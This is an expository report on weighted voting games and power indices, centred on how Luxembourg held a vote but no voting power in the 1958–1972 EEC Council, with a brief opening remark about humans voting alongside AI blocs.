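# Voting weight without power: dummy players, Luxembourg in the 1958 EEC Council, and humans among AI blocs

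## Weighted votes, quotas and pivotal parties

In weighted voting, members of a decision-making body cast different numbers of votes. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and larger states carry more votes in some international councils. A proposal passes if the votes for it reach a fixed total, the quota. A member with a tenth of the votes often has much more or much less than a tenth of the influence. A member can even hold votes that never change an outcome, however the others vote. Voting theorists call such a member a dummy, and their standard example is Luxembourg, which held one of the seventeen votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. The same arithmetic would apply to humans if they came to hold a small share of the votes in a body where blocs of AI systems held the rest.

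### Coalitions and what they can do

A weighted voting game consists of a quota and a list of parties, each with a weight. A party's weight is the number of votes it holds, or its share of the total. The usual notation puts the quota first, so [51; 50, 49, 1] describes three parties with 50, 49 and 1 votes, where a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A party may be a person, a state or a bloc, meaning a group that always casts all its votes the same way. Each party votes yes or no, and the basic theory ignores abstention. A coalition is any set of parties voting yes together. It wins if its total weight is at least the quota and loses otherwise.

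Three parties can form only eight coalitions, counting the empty one. Here are all eight for two small games, with the parties labelled A, B and C in order of weight.

| Voting yes | Total in [51; 50, 49, 1] | Result | Total in [10; 7, 6, 2] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | loses | 0 | loses |
| A | 50 | loses | 7 | loses |
| B | 49 | loses | 6 | loses |
| C | 1 | loses | 2 | loses |
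| A, B | 99 | wins | 13 | wins |
| A, C | 51 | wins | 9 | loses |
| B, C | 50 | loses | 8 | loses |
| A, B, C | 100 | wins | 15 | wins |

A party is pivotal for a losing coalition if the coalition would win once that party joined. In the game [51; 50, 49, 1], B and C are each pivotal only for the coalition consisting of A alone. B has forty-nine times as many votes as C, but they have equal power because swapping them in any coalition would not change the result.

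In [10; 7, 6, 2], an example from *A Look at Power* in the online textbook Math in Society, C is a dummy, meaning that it is pivotal for no coalition. Its two votes would matter only if some combination of A and B had 8 or 9 votes, and the only possible totals are 0, 6, 7 and 13.

Dummies can also be identified from minimal winning coalitions, which are winning coalitions that lose if any one member leaves. The game [51; 50, 49, 1] has two, A with B and A with C. The game [10; 7, 6, 2] has one, A with B. Mason and Parsley (2011), in *A Geometric and Combinatorial View of Weighted Voting*, define a dummy as a player who appears in no minimal winning coalition. This is equivalent to never being pivotal. Every member of a minimal winning coalition is pivotal for the rest of it. Conversely, if a party is pivotal for some coalition, we can add the party and then remove other members one at a time,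 as long as the coalition still wins without them. The result is a minimal winning coalition that includes the party, because the other members could not win without it even before any were removed. Malkevitch, in *Weighted Voting Games and Power Indices*, also requires a dummy to have positive weight, which excludes the unsurprising case of a party with no votes and no power.

A veto player is a party without which no coalition can win. Party A is a veto player in [51; 50, 49, 1], and both A and B are veto players in [10; 7, 6, 2]. A dictator is a party that can reach the quota alone, as the first party can in [10; 11, 3, 2]. If the quota is more than half the total weight, a dictator makes every other party a dummy, because they can neither pass a proposal without the dictator nor block one it supports.

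Voting weights are therefore a poor guide to power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, considers a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal, but none can alone, so the game is the same as [2; 1, 1, 1]. Mason and Parsley give a more extreme example, in which weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 with a quota of 0.51 produce the same winning coalitions as three equal thirds. The winning coalitions determine each member's power, and many different sets of weights can produce the same ones.

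The quota matters as much as the weights. If A, B and C have weights of 7, 6 and 2, a quota of 8 lets any two parties win, so all three have equal power. At 9, B and C can no longer win together, so A becomes a veto player and the winning coalitions are the same as in [51; 50, 49, 1]. From 10 to 13, C is a dummy. At 14 or 15, nothing passes without all three, so C has a veto. C therefore goes from ordinary player to dummy to veto player as the quota rises, so Math in Society oversimplifies when it describes a rising quota as moving every player from dummy to ordinary player to veto player.

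### Two measures of power

Measuring how much power a party has, rather than just whether it has any, requires a way to count how often it is pivotal. Two methods dominate the literature. For both, let n be the number of parties, and let v(S) be 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses. Then v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is 1 when party i is pivotal for S and 0 otherwise.

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the fraction of all coalitions of the other parties for which party i is pivotal:

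PB(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions S that do not contain i. In [51; 50, 49, 1] each party faces four coalitions of the other two. A is pivotal for three of them (B alone, C alone, and B with C), while B and C are each pivotal for one. The measure is therefore 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

The Shapley-Shubik index starts from orders of joining. Imagine the parties coming out in support of a proposal one after another. In each order exactly one party brings the coalition to the quota, and a party's index is the fraction of orders in which it is that party:

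SS(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of parties in S. The factorials give the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Three parties can be ordered in six ways. In [51; 50, 49, 1], B completes the coalition in the order A, B, C, C completes it in the order A, C, B, and A completes it in the other four. So the index is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

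For [10; 7, 6, 2] the two methods agree, giving 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B and nothing to C.

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index differ in their assumptions about how coalitions form. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is a party's probability of being pivotal if every coalition is equally likely, as when each party votes by independently tossing a fair coin. The Shapley-Shubik index is that probability if every order in which parties could join a coalition is equally likely. This is the same as making every coalition size equally likely, and then every coalition of a given size, so very small and very large coalitions count for more than in the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Napel offers a rationale for using orders. If the keenest supporters of a proposal declare themselves first, the party that completes the majority is the most reluctant of those whose votes are needed, and can ask for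 concessions on the details. The coin-tossing assumption fits votes on a finished proposal that comes from an outsider and that nobody can amend.

Both assumptions are plainly false of real parties, which have allies, rivals and settled opinions. The measures leave these out on purpose because they are meant to capture only the power that the rules confer. Lionel Penrose, the British geneticist and psychiatrist who devised the first such measure, also argued that voting is "much more at random than it appears to be to the voter", since nobody can easily predict a representative's future decisions. That seems a fair reason to judge a constitution this way, but a weak reason to rely on the measures to predict an upcoming vote.

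Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that the two methods measure different things. On their account, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure concerns influence over whether a proposal passes, and the Shapley-Shubik index concerns the share of a fixed prize that a party can expect. These shares must add up to one, but amounts of influence need not. Many writers have rescaled the Penrose-Banzhaf values to add up to one, and Felsenthal and Machover show how this misleads. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first voter has a measure of 1/4. If the fourth voter gains a vote, making the game [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], the first voter's measure rises to 3/8, because there are more ways for the others to be one vote short. The rescaled value falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so the first voter appears to have lost influence.

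None of these disputes affects a dummy. A party that is pivotal for no coalition scores zero on both measures, and would do so under any other probabilities for the coalitions. Both measures give every coalition a positive probability, so a party that is pivotal even once scores above zero.

### Where the idea came from

Politicians noticed the gap between votes and power before mathematicians did. Felsenthal and Machover trace the subject to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that large states would have more than their fair share of power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. In 1788 he published a rough attempt to measure this effect. Martin was right that power can be out of proportion to votes, but the House was a poor example, because under bloc voting each state's Penrose-Banzhaf power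 would have been almost exactly proportional to its votes.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described the dummy player, without using that name, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory. They observed that it may happen "that no minimal winning coalition contains a certain player". Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, finds the notion there and presumes that Lloyd Shapley was the first to use the term "dummy player" in its strict sense.

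Penrose published the first systematic measure in 1946, with the voting rules of the new United Nations in mind, and almost everyone forgot it. Shapley's 1953 paper set out axioms for the value of a cooperative game to a player, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* describes as the expected pay-off, and showed that only one formula satisfies them. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied that formula to committees a year later. In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer interested in the principle of one person, one vote, reinvented Penrose's approach without knowing of it. He proposed to measure a legislator's power by the "number of different situations in which he is able to determine the outcome". Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, based the method on the idea that a voting system exists to give each member "some chance, however small", of affecting decisions.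 A dummy has no such chance, so a system that contains one fails by that standard.

Writers use the word "dummy" in two senses. Strictly, as Mayer explains, a null player adds nothing to any coalition, while a dummy player adds to every coalition exactly what that player could achieve alone. Every null player is therefore a dummy, but so is a dictator, who wins alone and brings that same win to any coalition. These are the only two kinds of dummy in a voting game. Most writers ignore the distinction and say "dummy" when they mean a null player. This report does the same, using "dummy" to mean a party that is never pivotal, which excludes dictators.

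### Pivotal, indispensable, successful

A party might want any of three easily confused things from its votes: to be pivotal at least sometimes, to have a veto so that nothing passes without it, or just to be on the winning side.

A party can be dispensable without being a dummy. In Napel's council of 48%, 37% and 15%, any two members can pass a proposal without the third, so nobody has a veto. Yet each member is pivotal for two of the four possible coalitions of the others, which gives it a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1/2. A also scores 1/2 in [10; 7, 6, 2], but it has a veto. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring separately how often a party is critical when a proposal passes and how often it is critical when a proposal fails. Both figures are 1/2 for every member of Napel's council. A veto gives a party the power to block proposals but little power to get them passed.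 In [10; 7, 6, 2], A could have stopped every proposal that passes but rescued only a third of those that fail.

Success is different again. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, call a player successful if the outcome matches that player's vote, and decisive if a different vote would have changed the outcome. When every combination of votes is equally likely, a simple identity that goes back to Penrose connects the two:

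probability of success = 1/2 + 1/2 × PB(i)

If every party votes by coin toss, a dummy is on the winning side half the time. In [10; 7, 6, 2], a proposal passes only if A and B both vote yes. C is on the winning side in four of the eight possible combinations of votes, but its vote never affects the result. The political theorist Brian Barry wrote the general relation as success = luck + decisiveness. A dummy has zero decisiveness, so its success is all luck. Outside the coin-tossing model, C would win every vote if it always wanted whatever A and B jointly wanted, so a record of winning is not evidence of power.

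Abizadeh and Vetta object that all this ties power too closely to making the difference. Suppose three members decide by majority and all vote yes. No single member was decisive, since the proposal would have passed two to one anyway, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped to pass it. They therefore give a member partial credit by checking whether that member would have been decisive had one of the yes-voters voted no. This is true for two of the three possible switches, so each member earns 2/3 for the unanimous vote. In larger bodies they repeat the test, removing one more supporter of the outcome each time.

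The objection has force against the idea that only decisive voters exercise power, but it does not show that a dummy has any. The more generous measure gives a voter partial credit only if that voter would be decisive in some neighbouring division of the votes. A dummy is decisive in no division, so its power is still exactly zero.

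## Luxembourg in the EEC Council, 1958 to 1972

Luxembourg appears in textbooks because of one article of the Treaty of Rome. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty in March 1957 to found the European Economic Community, which later grew into the European Union. The Community's Council of Ministers had one minister from each government and took most of the important decisions. Many began as proposals from the Commission, whose nine members had to act independently of their governments.

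Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* (1957; English text published by CVCE, an online archive of European integration) sets the Council's voting rules. When a decision needs a "qualified majority", Germany, France and Italy have four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands have two each, and Luxembourg has one. A proposal needs 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

These weights look generous to Luxembourg. It had one vote for its 310,000 people, while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million (Leech 2003, *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*). Luxembourg had 5.9% of the votes and about 0.2% of the population, based on figures in *Smaller States and the New Voting Weights in the Council* (Hosli 2000).

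### Why Luxembourg's vote never counted

The rule was the weighted voting game [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Luxembourg had one vote, so it could turn a losing coalition into a winning one only if the coalition's other members had exactly 11 votes. The other five states all had even numbers of votes, which can never add up to 11, so Luxembourg was a dummy.

The minimal winning coalitions lead to the same result. The four are Germany, France and Italy together, and any two of those three with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Each has exactly 12 votes, and none includes Luxembourg.

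Belgium is pivotal when the rest of the coalition has 10 or 11 votes, which means two of the three large states plus the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. There are three ways to choose the two large states, so Belgium is pivotal for 6 of the 32 possible coalitions of the other members. Its Penrose-Banzhaf measure is therefore 6/32, or 3/16, and the Netherlands has the same. Each large state is pivotal for 10 of the 32, which gives 5/16. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, report the same values. They also calculate that if every state voted by coin toss, France would be on the winning side in 42 of 64 cases, Belgium in 38, and Luxembourg in 32, or exactly half.

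The Shapley-Shubik index is 7/30 for each large state, 3/20 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) gives these values as 23.33%, 15% and 0%.

Luxembourg lacked power because of the quota as much as because of its single vote. Each large state had four votes, and the three small states had to supply any votes still needed to reach the quota. If the quota is even, the number still needed is also even. Belgium or the Netherlands can supply two votes, and both together can supply four, so Luxembourg's one vote never helps. If the quota is odd, the small states can decide the outcome when 1, 3 or 5 votes are needed. Any one of them can supply one vote, any two can supply three, and all three together can supply five. Luxembourg is then interchangeable with Belgium, which has twice its votes. Raising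 the quota from 12 to 13 would have given Luxembourg the same Penrose-Banzhaf measure as Belgium and the Netherlands, 1/8, instead of zero.

Article 44 of the treaty contained an odd-numbered quota. It let the Council decide, by a majority of nine weighted votes, what to do with any minimum prices for farm products that remained at the end of the transitional period. For that one decision Luxembourg had a measure of 3/16, the same as Belgium.

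The treaty also made Luxembourg a dummy, for a different reason, in votes on the budget of the European Social Fund, which helped to retrain and resettle workers. Germany and France had 32 votes each, Italy 20, Belgium 8, the Netherlands 7 and Luxembourg 1, with a quota of 67. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 66 votes. Parity does not rule out that total, but no combination of the other countries' votes produces it, and the nearest possible totals are 64 and 67.

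### Decisions without a Commission proposal

Article 148 contained two weighted voting rules, as *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* explains. Twelve votes were enough where the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the Commission. In all other cases, the 12 votes had to come from at least four of the six states. Leech therefore goes too far in stating the strongest form of the textbook claim, that Luxembourg had "no voting power whatsoever over any decision taken by QMV" (qualified majority voting).

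The extra condition changes the result for only one coalition. Germany, France and Italy together have 12 votes, but they now need a fourth state, which can be Luxembourg. Every other coalition with at least 12 votes already has at least four members. Mayer shows that this four-state rule is equivalent to the game [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1]. In that game the three large states have 9 votes and need one more from any other state. Two large states with Belgium and the Netherlands have exactly 10 and win, while two large states with Luxembourg and either Belgium or the Netherlands have 9 and lose. Luxembourg is therefore pivotal for one of the 32 possible coalitions of the other five states.

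The four-state rule covered fewer subjects than the twelve-vote rule, but some were important. The Council used it to adopt the Community's general budget, to grant financial help to a member with balance-of-payments difficulties, and to set the salaries of commissioners and judges.

Under Article 148, the treaty's default was a majority of the members rather than a weighted vote. Where an article named no other majority, any four states could pass a proposal, and Luxembourg's vote counted as much as France's. Mayer notes that most of the Council's decisions required weighted votes or unanimity. However, the default applied to Article 49, on the free movement of workers, and Article 128, on the principles of vocational training.

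The table gives each state's Penrose-Banzhaf measure under the different rules, in thirty-seconds to make comparison easier.

| Rule | Germany, France, Italy (each) | Belgium, Netherlands (each) | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 votes, on a Commission proposal | 10/32 | 6/32 | 0 |
| 12 votes from at least four states | 9/32 | 7/32 | 1/32 |
| 9 votes, on minimum farm prices | 14/32 | 6/32 | 6/32 |
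| Any four states | 10/32 | 10/32 | 10/32 |
| Unanimity | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 1/32 under both unanimity and the four-state rule. Yet it could block every proposal under unanimity, while under the four-state rule its departure would defeat only one of the 13 winning coalitions. The measure is low for every state under unanimity because a proposal rarely comes within one vote of passing when states vote at random.

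### Matters that needed unanimity

At first, Luxembourg had a veto over much of what the Council did. Article 8 set a twelve-year transitional period for building the common market, divided into three four-year stages. Many articles required unanimity for the first one or two stages and a qualified majority afterwards. Without extensions, the stages would end at the close of 1961, 1965 and 1969.

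| Unanimity required | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| During the first stage | Directives on the right to set up a business or provide services in another member state; recognition of diplomas; national laws that distorted competition |
| During the first two stages | Common agricultural policy; transport; movement of capital; trade negotiations with other countries |
| With no time limit | Social security for migrant workers; indirect taxes; harmonising national laws for the common market; powers the treaty had not provided; new members; association agreements |

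The first stage could end after four years only if the Council agreed unanimously that the Community had met the essential aims of that stage. If a state refused, the stage continued for another year, and a state could refuse again a year later. After six years a qualified majority was enough, though a state in the minority could demand arbitration.

Mayer mentions in a footnote that every country had a veto until the end of 1965. This is roughly right for the most important subjects, but the treaty allowed the Council to decide some others by qualified majority from the beginning. On a Commission proposal, it could ban discrimination by nationality, grant a state tariff quotas on goods its suppliers could not provide, extend the list of agricultural products and regulate state aid. Luxembourg was a dummy on those subjects from 1958, and on agriculture, transport and trade from the end of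 the second stage.

Even where the twelve-vote rule applied, Luxembourg had one power that the game [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1] leaves out. Under Article 149, the Council could amend a Commission proposal only by unanimity. If the other five members all wanted to change a clause, they needed the consent of either Luxembourg or the Commission, which could revise its own text until the Council had acted. Luxembourg could therefore help to hold the Council to the Commission's wording, although its vote could not affect whether the unamended proposal passed. This gave Luxembourg some protection when it preferred the Commission's text to what its partners wanted, but not when it disliked the text itself.

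To veto a decision that required unanimity, a state had to vote against it openly, because under Article 148 abstentions did not prevent a unanimous decision. Under weighted voting, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against, because the proposal still needed 12 votes in favour.

### Why ministers seldom used the weighted rule

The change planned for the start of 1966 would have made the twelve-vote rule far more important. France stopped attending six months before the change was due. Its permanent representative left Brussels on 6 July 1965, and the boycott that followed became known as the "empty chair" crisis. CVCE describes it as the first time a member state had halted the Community's operations. Mayer lists disagreements over farm prices, British membership and the budgetary powers of the European Parliament among the causes.

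France's absence during the crisis left the other five states with 13 votes. Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands together had exactly the 12 needed to pass a Commission proposal, so if the five had voted on one, any of those four could have defeated it, but Luxembourg could not. The same four states would also have satisfied the four-state rule, so Luxembourg was a dummy under both weighted rules for as long as France stayed away.

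The six settled the dispute on 29 January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the meetings where they negotiated it. According to Mayer, when a decision affected a state's vital interests, the members would keep negotiating until they found something they could all accept. In effect, each state had an informal veto. Antonakakis and colleagues report the prevailing legal view that the compromise was a political declaration and did not change the treaty or the Council's power to vote. They therefore ignore it when they calculate power indices, but warn readers to bear it in mind.

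The Luxembourg compromise mattered a good deal in practice. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) treat it as having given every member a veto until the mid-1980s. They cite the Council's own figure of 40 legislative proposals adopted by qualified majority in 1986, three times as many as in 1985. The 1985 total was therefore about 13, almost twenty years after the treaty had opened most of the common market to majority decisions. These figures come from well after 1972 and from a larger Community, so they are only indirect evidence for the years when Luxembourg was a dummy.

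Under the treaty's timetable, majority voting extended to a long list of new subjects on 1 January 1966, and the Luxembourg Compromise followed four weeks later. Luxembourg had a formal veto on most of the large questions before then and an informal one afterwards. It was formally powerless under the majority rule, as in the textbook case, but for most of the period either the rule covered a limited set of subjects or ministers avoided using it.

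The weights may still have mattered. Hosli argues that although ministers usually looked for consensus, the option of calling a vote affected how they bargained and which compromises they considered. She quotes Axel Moberg's remark that voting power is "constantly in the minds of all participants". Antonakakis and colleagues describe a similar effect, "shadow voting", in which members' formal votes influence negotiations that never reach a ballot. If so, a dummy could be disadvantaged even when no vote was held, because a minister counting likely supporters would have no reason to seek Luxembourg's support. How much this disadvantaged Luxembourg is hard to tell, since its partners also had to consider its veto.

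### The 1973 enlargement

Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community in 1973, and the members replaced the old weights. The amended Article 148, in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community*, gives ten votes each to Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, five each to Belgium and the Netherlands, three each to Denmark and Ireland, and two to Luxembourg. The quota for a Commission proposal was 41 of the 58 votes.

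Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1/17 (5.9%) to 2/58 (3.4%), but its power rose. Its two votes were pivotal if the other members of a coalition had 39 or 40 votes. No combination of the other eight states had 39, but five had 40: the four large states on their own, or any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. The other eight could form 256 possible coalitions, so Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf measure was 5/256, or 0.0195, as in Felsenthal and Machover's table. Its Shapley-Shubik index was 1/105, just under 1%.

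Luxembourg's power was still very small. Denmark and Ireland each had three votes and a measure of 0.082, more than four times Luxembourg's. The quota of 41 again disadvantaged Luxembourg, since any other quota from 39 to 45 would have given it more power.

Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, named this kind of result the paradox of new members. An existing member can gain power when a voting body adds members, even though the additions ought to dilute everyone's power. They found real instances in the Council and in the American Electoral College. Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, found that a standard model of bargaining under majority rule, like power indices, predicts the paradox for past enlargements.

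The 1973 case, however, differs from the paradox as Montero states it, in which the existing members keep the same votes and the decision rule stays the same. In 1973 all six had new weights, but these would not have given Luxembourg power without the new members. If the original six had adopted weights of 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 2 without admitting anyone, a quota in the old proportion would have been 30 out of 42. Luxembourg's vote would then have mattered only when the other members in favour had 28 or 29 votes between them. Their weights are all multiples of five, so Luxembourg would have remained a dummy.

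Greece's accession in 1981 is a clearer example. The nine existing members kept their votes, Greece received five, and the quota became 45 out of 63, almost the same proportion as before. Felsenthal and Machover's figures show that Luxembourg's measure rose from 0.0195 to 0.0508, equal to Denmark's and Ireland's. It fell back to 0.0195 when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, though Luxembourg had two votes throughout. Felsenthal and Machover attribute its gains mostly to "blunders in allocating weights", and it is hard to see why anyone would have intended this sequence.

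Luxembourg's gain in 1973 also depends on the weighted rule. For decisions without a Commission proposal, the enlarged Council required 41 votes from at least six of the nine states. Luxembourg was pivotal for eight of the 256 possible coalitions of the other states. Four of these consist of the four large states plus one other member, where Luxembourg supplies the sixth state. The other four consist of three large states with Belgium and the Netherlands, where it supplies both the sixth state and the missing vote. This share, 1/32, is the same as Luxembourg had under the four-state rule before 1973, so enlargement raised its power only under the rule for Commission proposals, where it had previously had none.

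### Whether the drafters noticed

Nobody has settled whether the drafters of the 1957 rule knew that it gave Luxembourg no voting power. Judging from the numbers, Leech calls it an "apparent error". Mayer asks whether Luxembourg overlooked the problem or expected to have influence through its alliance with Belgium and the Netherlands, and leaves the question open.

The treaty's quota of 12 equals the combined weight of the three large states, Germany, France and Italy, and the four-state condition disqualifies only the coalition of those three alone. Whoever drafted Article 148 had evidently considered what they could do together. Hosli finds another sign of deliberate design in the quota, which stayed at about 71% of the total through every enlargement up to 1995. None of this shows that anyone checked Luxembourg's voting power.

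The Social Fund weights are more suggestive. They closely follow the states' contributions to the fund, except that Luxembourg paid 0.2% and received 1% of the votes. Someone apparently rounded its share up to a whole vote, even though that vote could not affect any decision. This looks more like an oversight than a plan, although the vote may have been a courtesy that nobody expected to matter.

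Luxembourg's government cared about its standing. *Le Luxembourg face aux traités de Rome* counts a full place in the Council of the earlier Coal and Steel Community among the country's gains. Yet the weights stayed unchanged for fifteen years. In 1961 *The Treaty of Rome*, an article in the British weekly The Spectator, listed Luxembourg's one vote as part of the Council's "weighted voting-power". In 1965 the six reused the weights for some Coal and Steel decisions in the *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission*, this time with the four-state condition attached.

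Scholars were also slow to notice. Brams and Affuso discussed Luxembourg's position in a 1976 paper, more than three years after the voting rule had lapsed. Mayer points out that this paper already distinguished the twelve-vote rule from the four-state rule, though Leech credits the discovery to their 1985 paper. The proof needs only the fact that even numbers add up to even numbers, so a lack of mathematics does not explain the delay.

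Oversight seems the likelier explanation, and the vetoes help explain it. A negotiator for Luxembourg in 1957 could expect at least eight years of unanimity on farm policy, transport and trade, and permanent unanimity on taxation and new members. With that much protection, the negotiator had little reason to work out what Luxembourg's single vote would be worth in the remaining cases.

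## When a positive weight has no power

Parity made Luxembourg's vote useless under the twelve-vote rule, but a party can be just as powerless when the weights have no common factor, and a single test identifies powerless parties in every case.

### The pivotal range

Suppose a party has weight w and the quota is q. Its pivotal range runs from q − w up to, but not including, q. The party is a dummy exactly when no coalition of the other parties has a total weight in that range.

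If a coalition's total lies in the range, it is below q, so the coalition loses. Adding w brings the total to at least q, so the coalition wins once the party joins, and the party is pivotal. Conversely, if the party is pivotal for some coalition, that coalition loses without the party and wins with it. The coalition's total without the party is therefore below q and at least q − w, so it lies in the range.

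When votes are whole numbers, the range contains one total for every vote the party holds. A party with more votes has a wider range, but the other parties may still be unable to form any total in it. *L'évolution du pouvoir de vote des communes au sein des communautés d'agglomération* (Blancard, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2020) describes a case on the French island of Réunion. In 1997 five communes there formed a joint authority, the Civis, with 15, 10, 5, 5 and 4 delegates and a majority of 20. If each commune's delegates vote together, the smallest commune, Cilaos, has a pivotal range from 16 to 19. The other communes can only form multiples of five, so Cilaos had no power despite holding about a tenth of the seats. In 2008 a sixth commune joined with five delegates, and the majority rose to 23. Cilaos still had four delegates, but its range now ran from 19 to 22. The others could form a total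 of 20, so Cilaos now had some power.

A dummy cannot block decisions either. A party can block a proposal only if the other supporters would win with that party's vote and lose without it, which is the same condition as before.

*Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* (Béal, Deschamps and colleagues, 2021) describes blocking as a voting game of its own, the "dual" game. If the votes total W and the quota is q, a coalition can block when it holds at least W − q + 1 votes, because the rest then cannot reach q. A party with w votes is pivotal in the dual game if the other members of a coalition can block only with its help. Those members then have between W − q + 1 − w and W − q votes, which leaves between q − w and q − 1 votes among the remaining parties. With a total in that range, the remaining parties need the party's votes to reach q in the original game, so the two games have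 the same dummies.

Another authority on Réunion has four communes with 24, 19, 3 and 2 delegates. Blancard and colleagues calculate that a two-thirds rule, which they set at 33 of the 48 votes, would leave the two smallest communes with no power. Blocking a proposal would take 16 votes, so either large commune could do it alone, but the two small ones have only five votes together.

Dummies gain no power by forming a bloc. Adding one dummy to a coalition never changes the result, and neither does adding a second, so a bloc of dummies is itself a dummy. Dummies don't affect the other voters' power either. Abizadeh and Vetta require any reasonable measure of power to give the existing voters the same scores after a dummy joins.

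A dummy also cannot gain power by dividing its weight among several identities, the tactic studied in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014). If one of these identities were pivotal, some coalition of the other parties would lose on its own but win with all the identities added, so the undivided party would have been pivotal too.

### How much weight a dummy can hold

In 1964 the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, used the rule [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. The town of Hempstead had two supervisors with 31 votes each. Oyster Bay had 28 votes, North Hempstead had 21, and the cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove had 2 each.

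Any two of the three largest holders had at least 59 votes and could pass a proposal. Any one of them with all three smaller holders had at most 56 and could not. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove were therefore dummies. North Hempstead had 18% of the votes, but it could change the result only if the other holders cast between 37 and 57 votes in favor, and their possible totals jumped from 35 to 59. Banzhaf, who was campaigning against weighted voting in American local government, published his criticism the next year in "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work".

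A quota of 60 would have given all three some power. One Hempstead supervisor and Oyster Bay would then have been one vote short, and any of the three could have supplied it. North Hempstead's 21 votes would have given it the same power as Glen Cove's two, since each would have been pivotal for 2 of the 32 coalitions of the others. All of this assumes that Hempstead's two supervisors voted independently, because together they had 62 votes and could pass anything.

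A dummy can hold a larger share of the total weight than North Hempstead did, but the share is always less than a third unless some party is a dictator. To see why, let the weights add up to 1.

1. The other parties together must reach the quota. If they fell short, the dummy would be pivotal when everyone else voted yes. So w is at most 1 − q.
2. No other party reaches the quota alone, and none has a weight in the dummy's pivotal range. Each therefore weighs less than q − w.
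3. Add the other parties one at a time. Their total starts below the pivotal range and ends above it without landing in it, so a single party must carry the total across. That party weighs more than w.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give w < q − w, so w is less than half of q.

If q is at most two-thirds, half of q is at most a third. If q is higher, 1 − q is less than a third. Either way, w is below a third, and under a simple majority it is below about a quarter.

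The limit applies to the combined weight of all dummies, because a bloc of dummies is itself a dummy. The three dummies in Nassau County together had 25 of 115 votes (22%), close to the most that a simple majority allows. With a two-thirds quota, a dummy can be nearly as large as the parties that hold all the power. In [67; 34, 34, 32], the third party's 32 votes never matter, because the first two parties reach the quota together and neither reaches it with only the third.

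### Which parties a quota can make powerless

Changing the quota moves a party's pivotal range but not the others' possible totals. Some quota will therefore make the party a dummy if two neighbouring totals, t and the larger u, differ by more than its weight w. Any quota above t + w and no higher than u puts the whole range between those totals. If no gap is that wide, the range always contains a total. In [10; 7, 6, 2], the third party's pivotal range lies in the gap between 7 and 13. Quotas from 3 to 6 would also make that party a dummy, because they put its range in the gap between 0 and 6.

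Listing every total soon becomes impractical, because each added party can double the number of totals. But the weights alone are enough to determine whether any quota would make a party a dummy. Some quota makes party i a dummy exactly when a heavier party, j, outweighs all the parties lighter than j combined, including i.

One direction is easy to prove. Let L be the combined weight of the parties lighter than j, excluding i. Among coalitions without i, those containing only parties lighter than j weigh at most L, and the rest weigh at least as much as j. So none of these coalitions has a total between L and j's weight, and that gap is wider than i's weight.

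For the other direction, suppose no party j meets the condition. We can build the list of totals by starting from the single total 0 and adding the other parties from lightest to heaviest. Each new party adds a copy of the existing list, shifted up by that party's weight. The copy begins at the new party's weight, and the old list ends at the combined weight of the parties already added. By assumption, the new party's weight exceeds that combined weight by no more than i's weight, so no step can create a gap wider than i's weight.

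A party i that is lighter than every other can therefore always be made a dummy. The condition holds because the next lightest party outweighs i and has only i below it. One quota that does this is the combined weight of all the other parties. Each of them then has a veto, and i is not needed. If the quota rises by one vote, i has a veto too.

Heavier parties are often safe from being dummies, whatever the quota. Béal and colleagues' paper gives the example of the Union Technique de l'Electricité, a French association for electrical standards, which gave its five colleges of members 35%, 27%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the votes, with a quota of 51. The 27% college cannot be a dummy at any quota, because only the 35% college outweighs it, and 35 is less than 27 + 22 + 8 + 8. The 22% college is safe for the same reason. The 8% colleges can be dummies, because 22 is more than 8 + 8. They are dummies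 at quotas from 17 to 22 and from 79 to 84, but not at 51.

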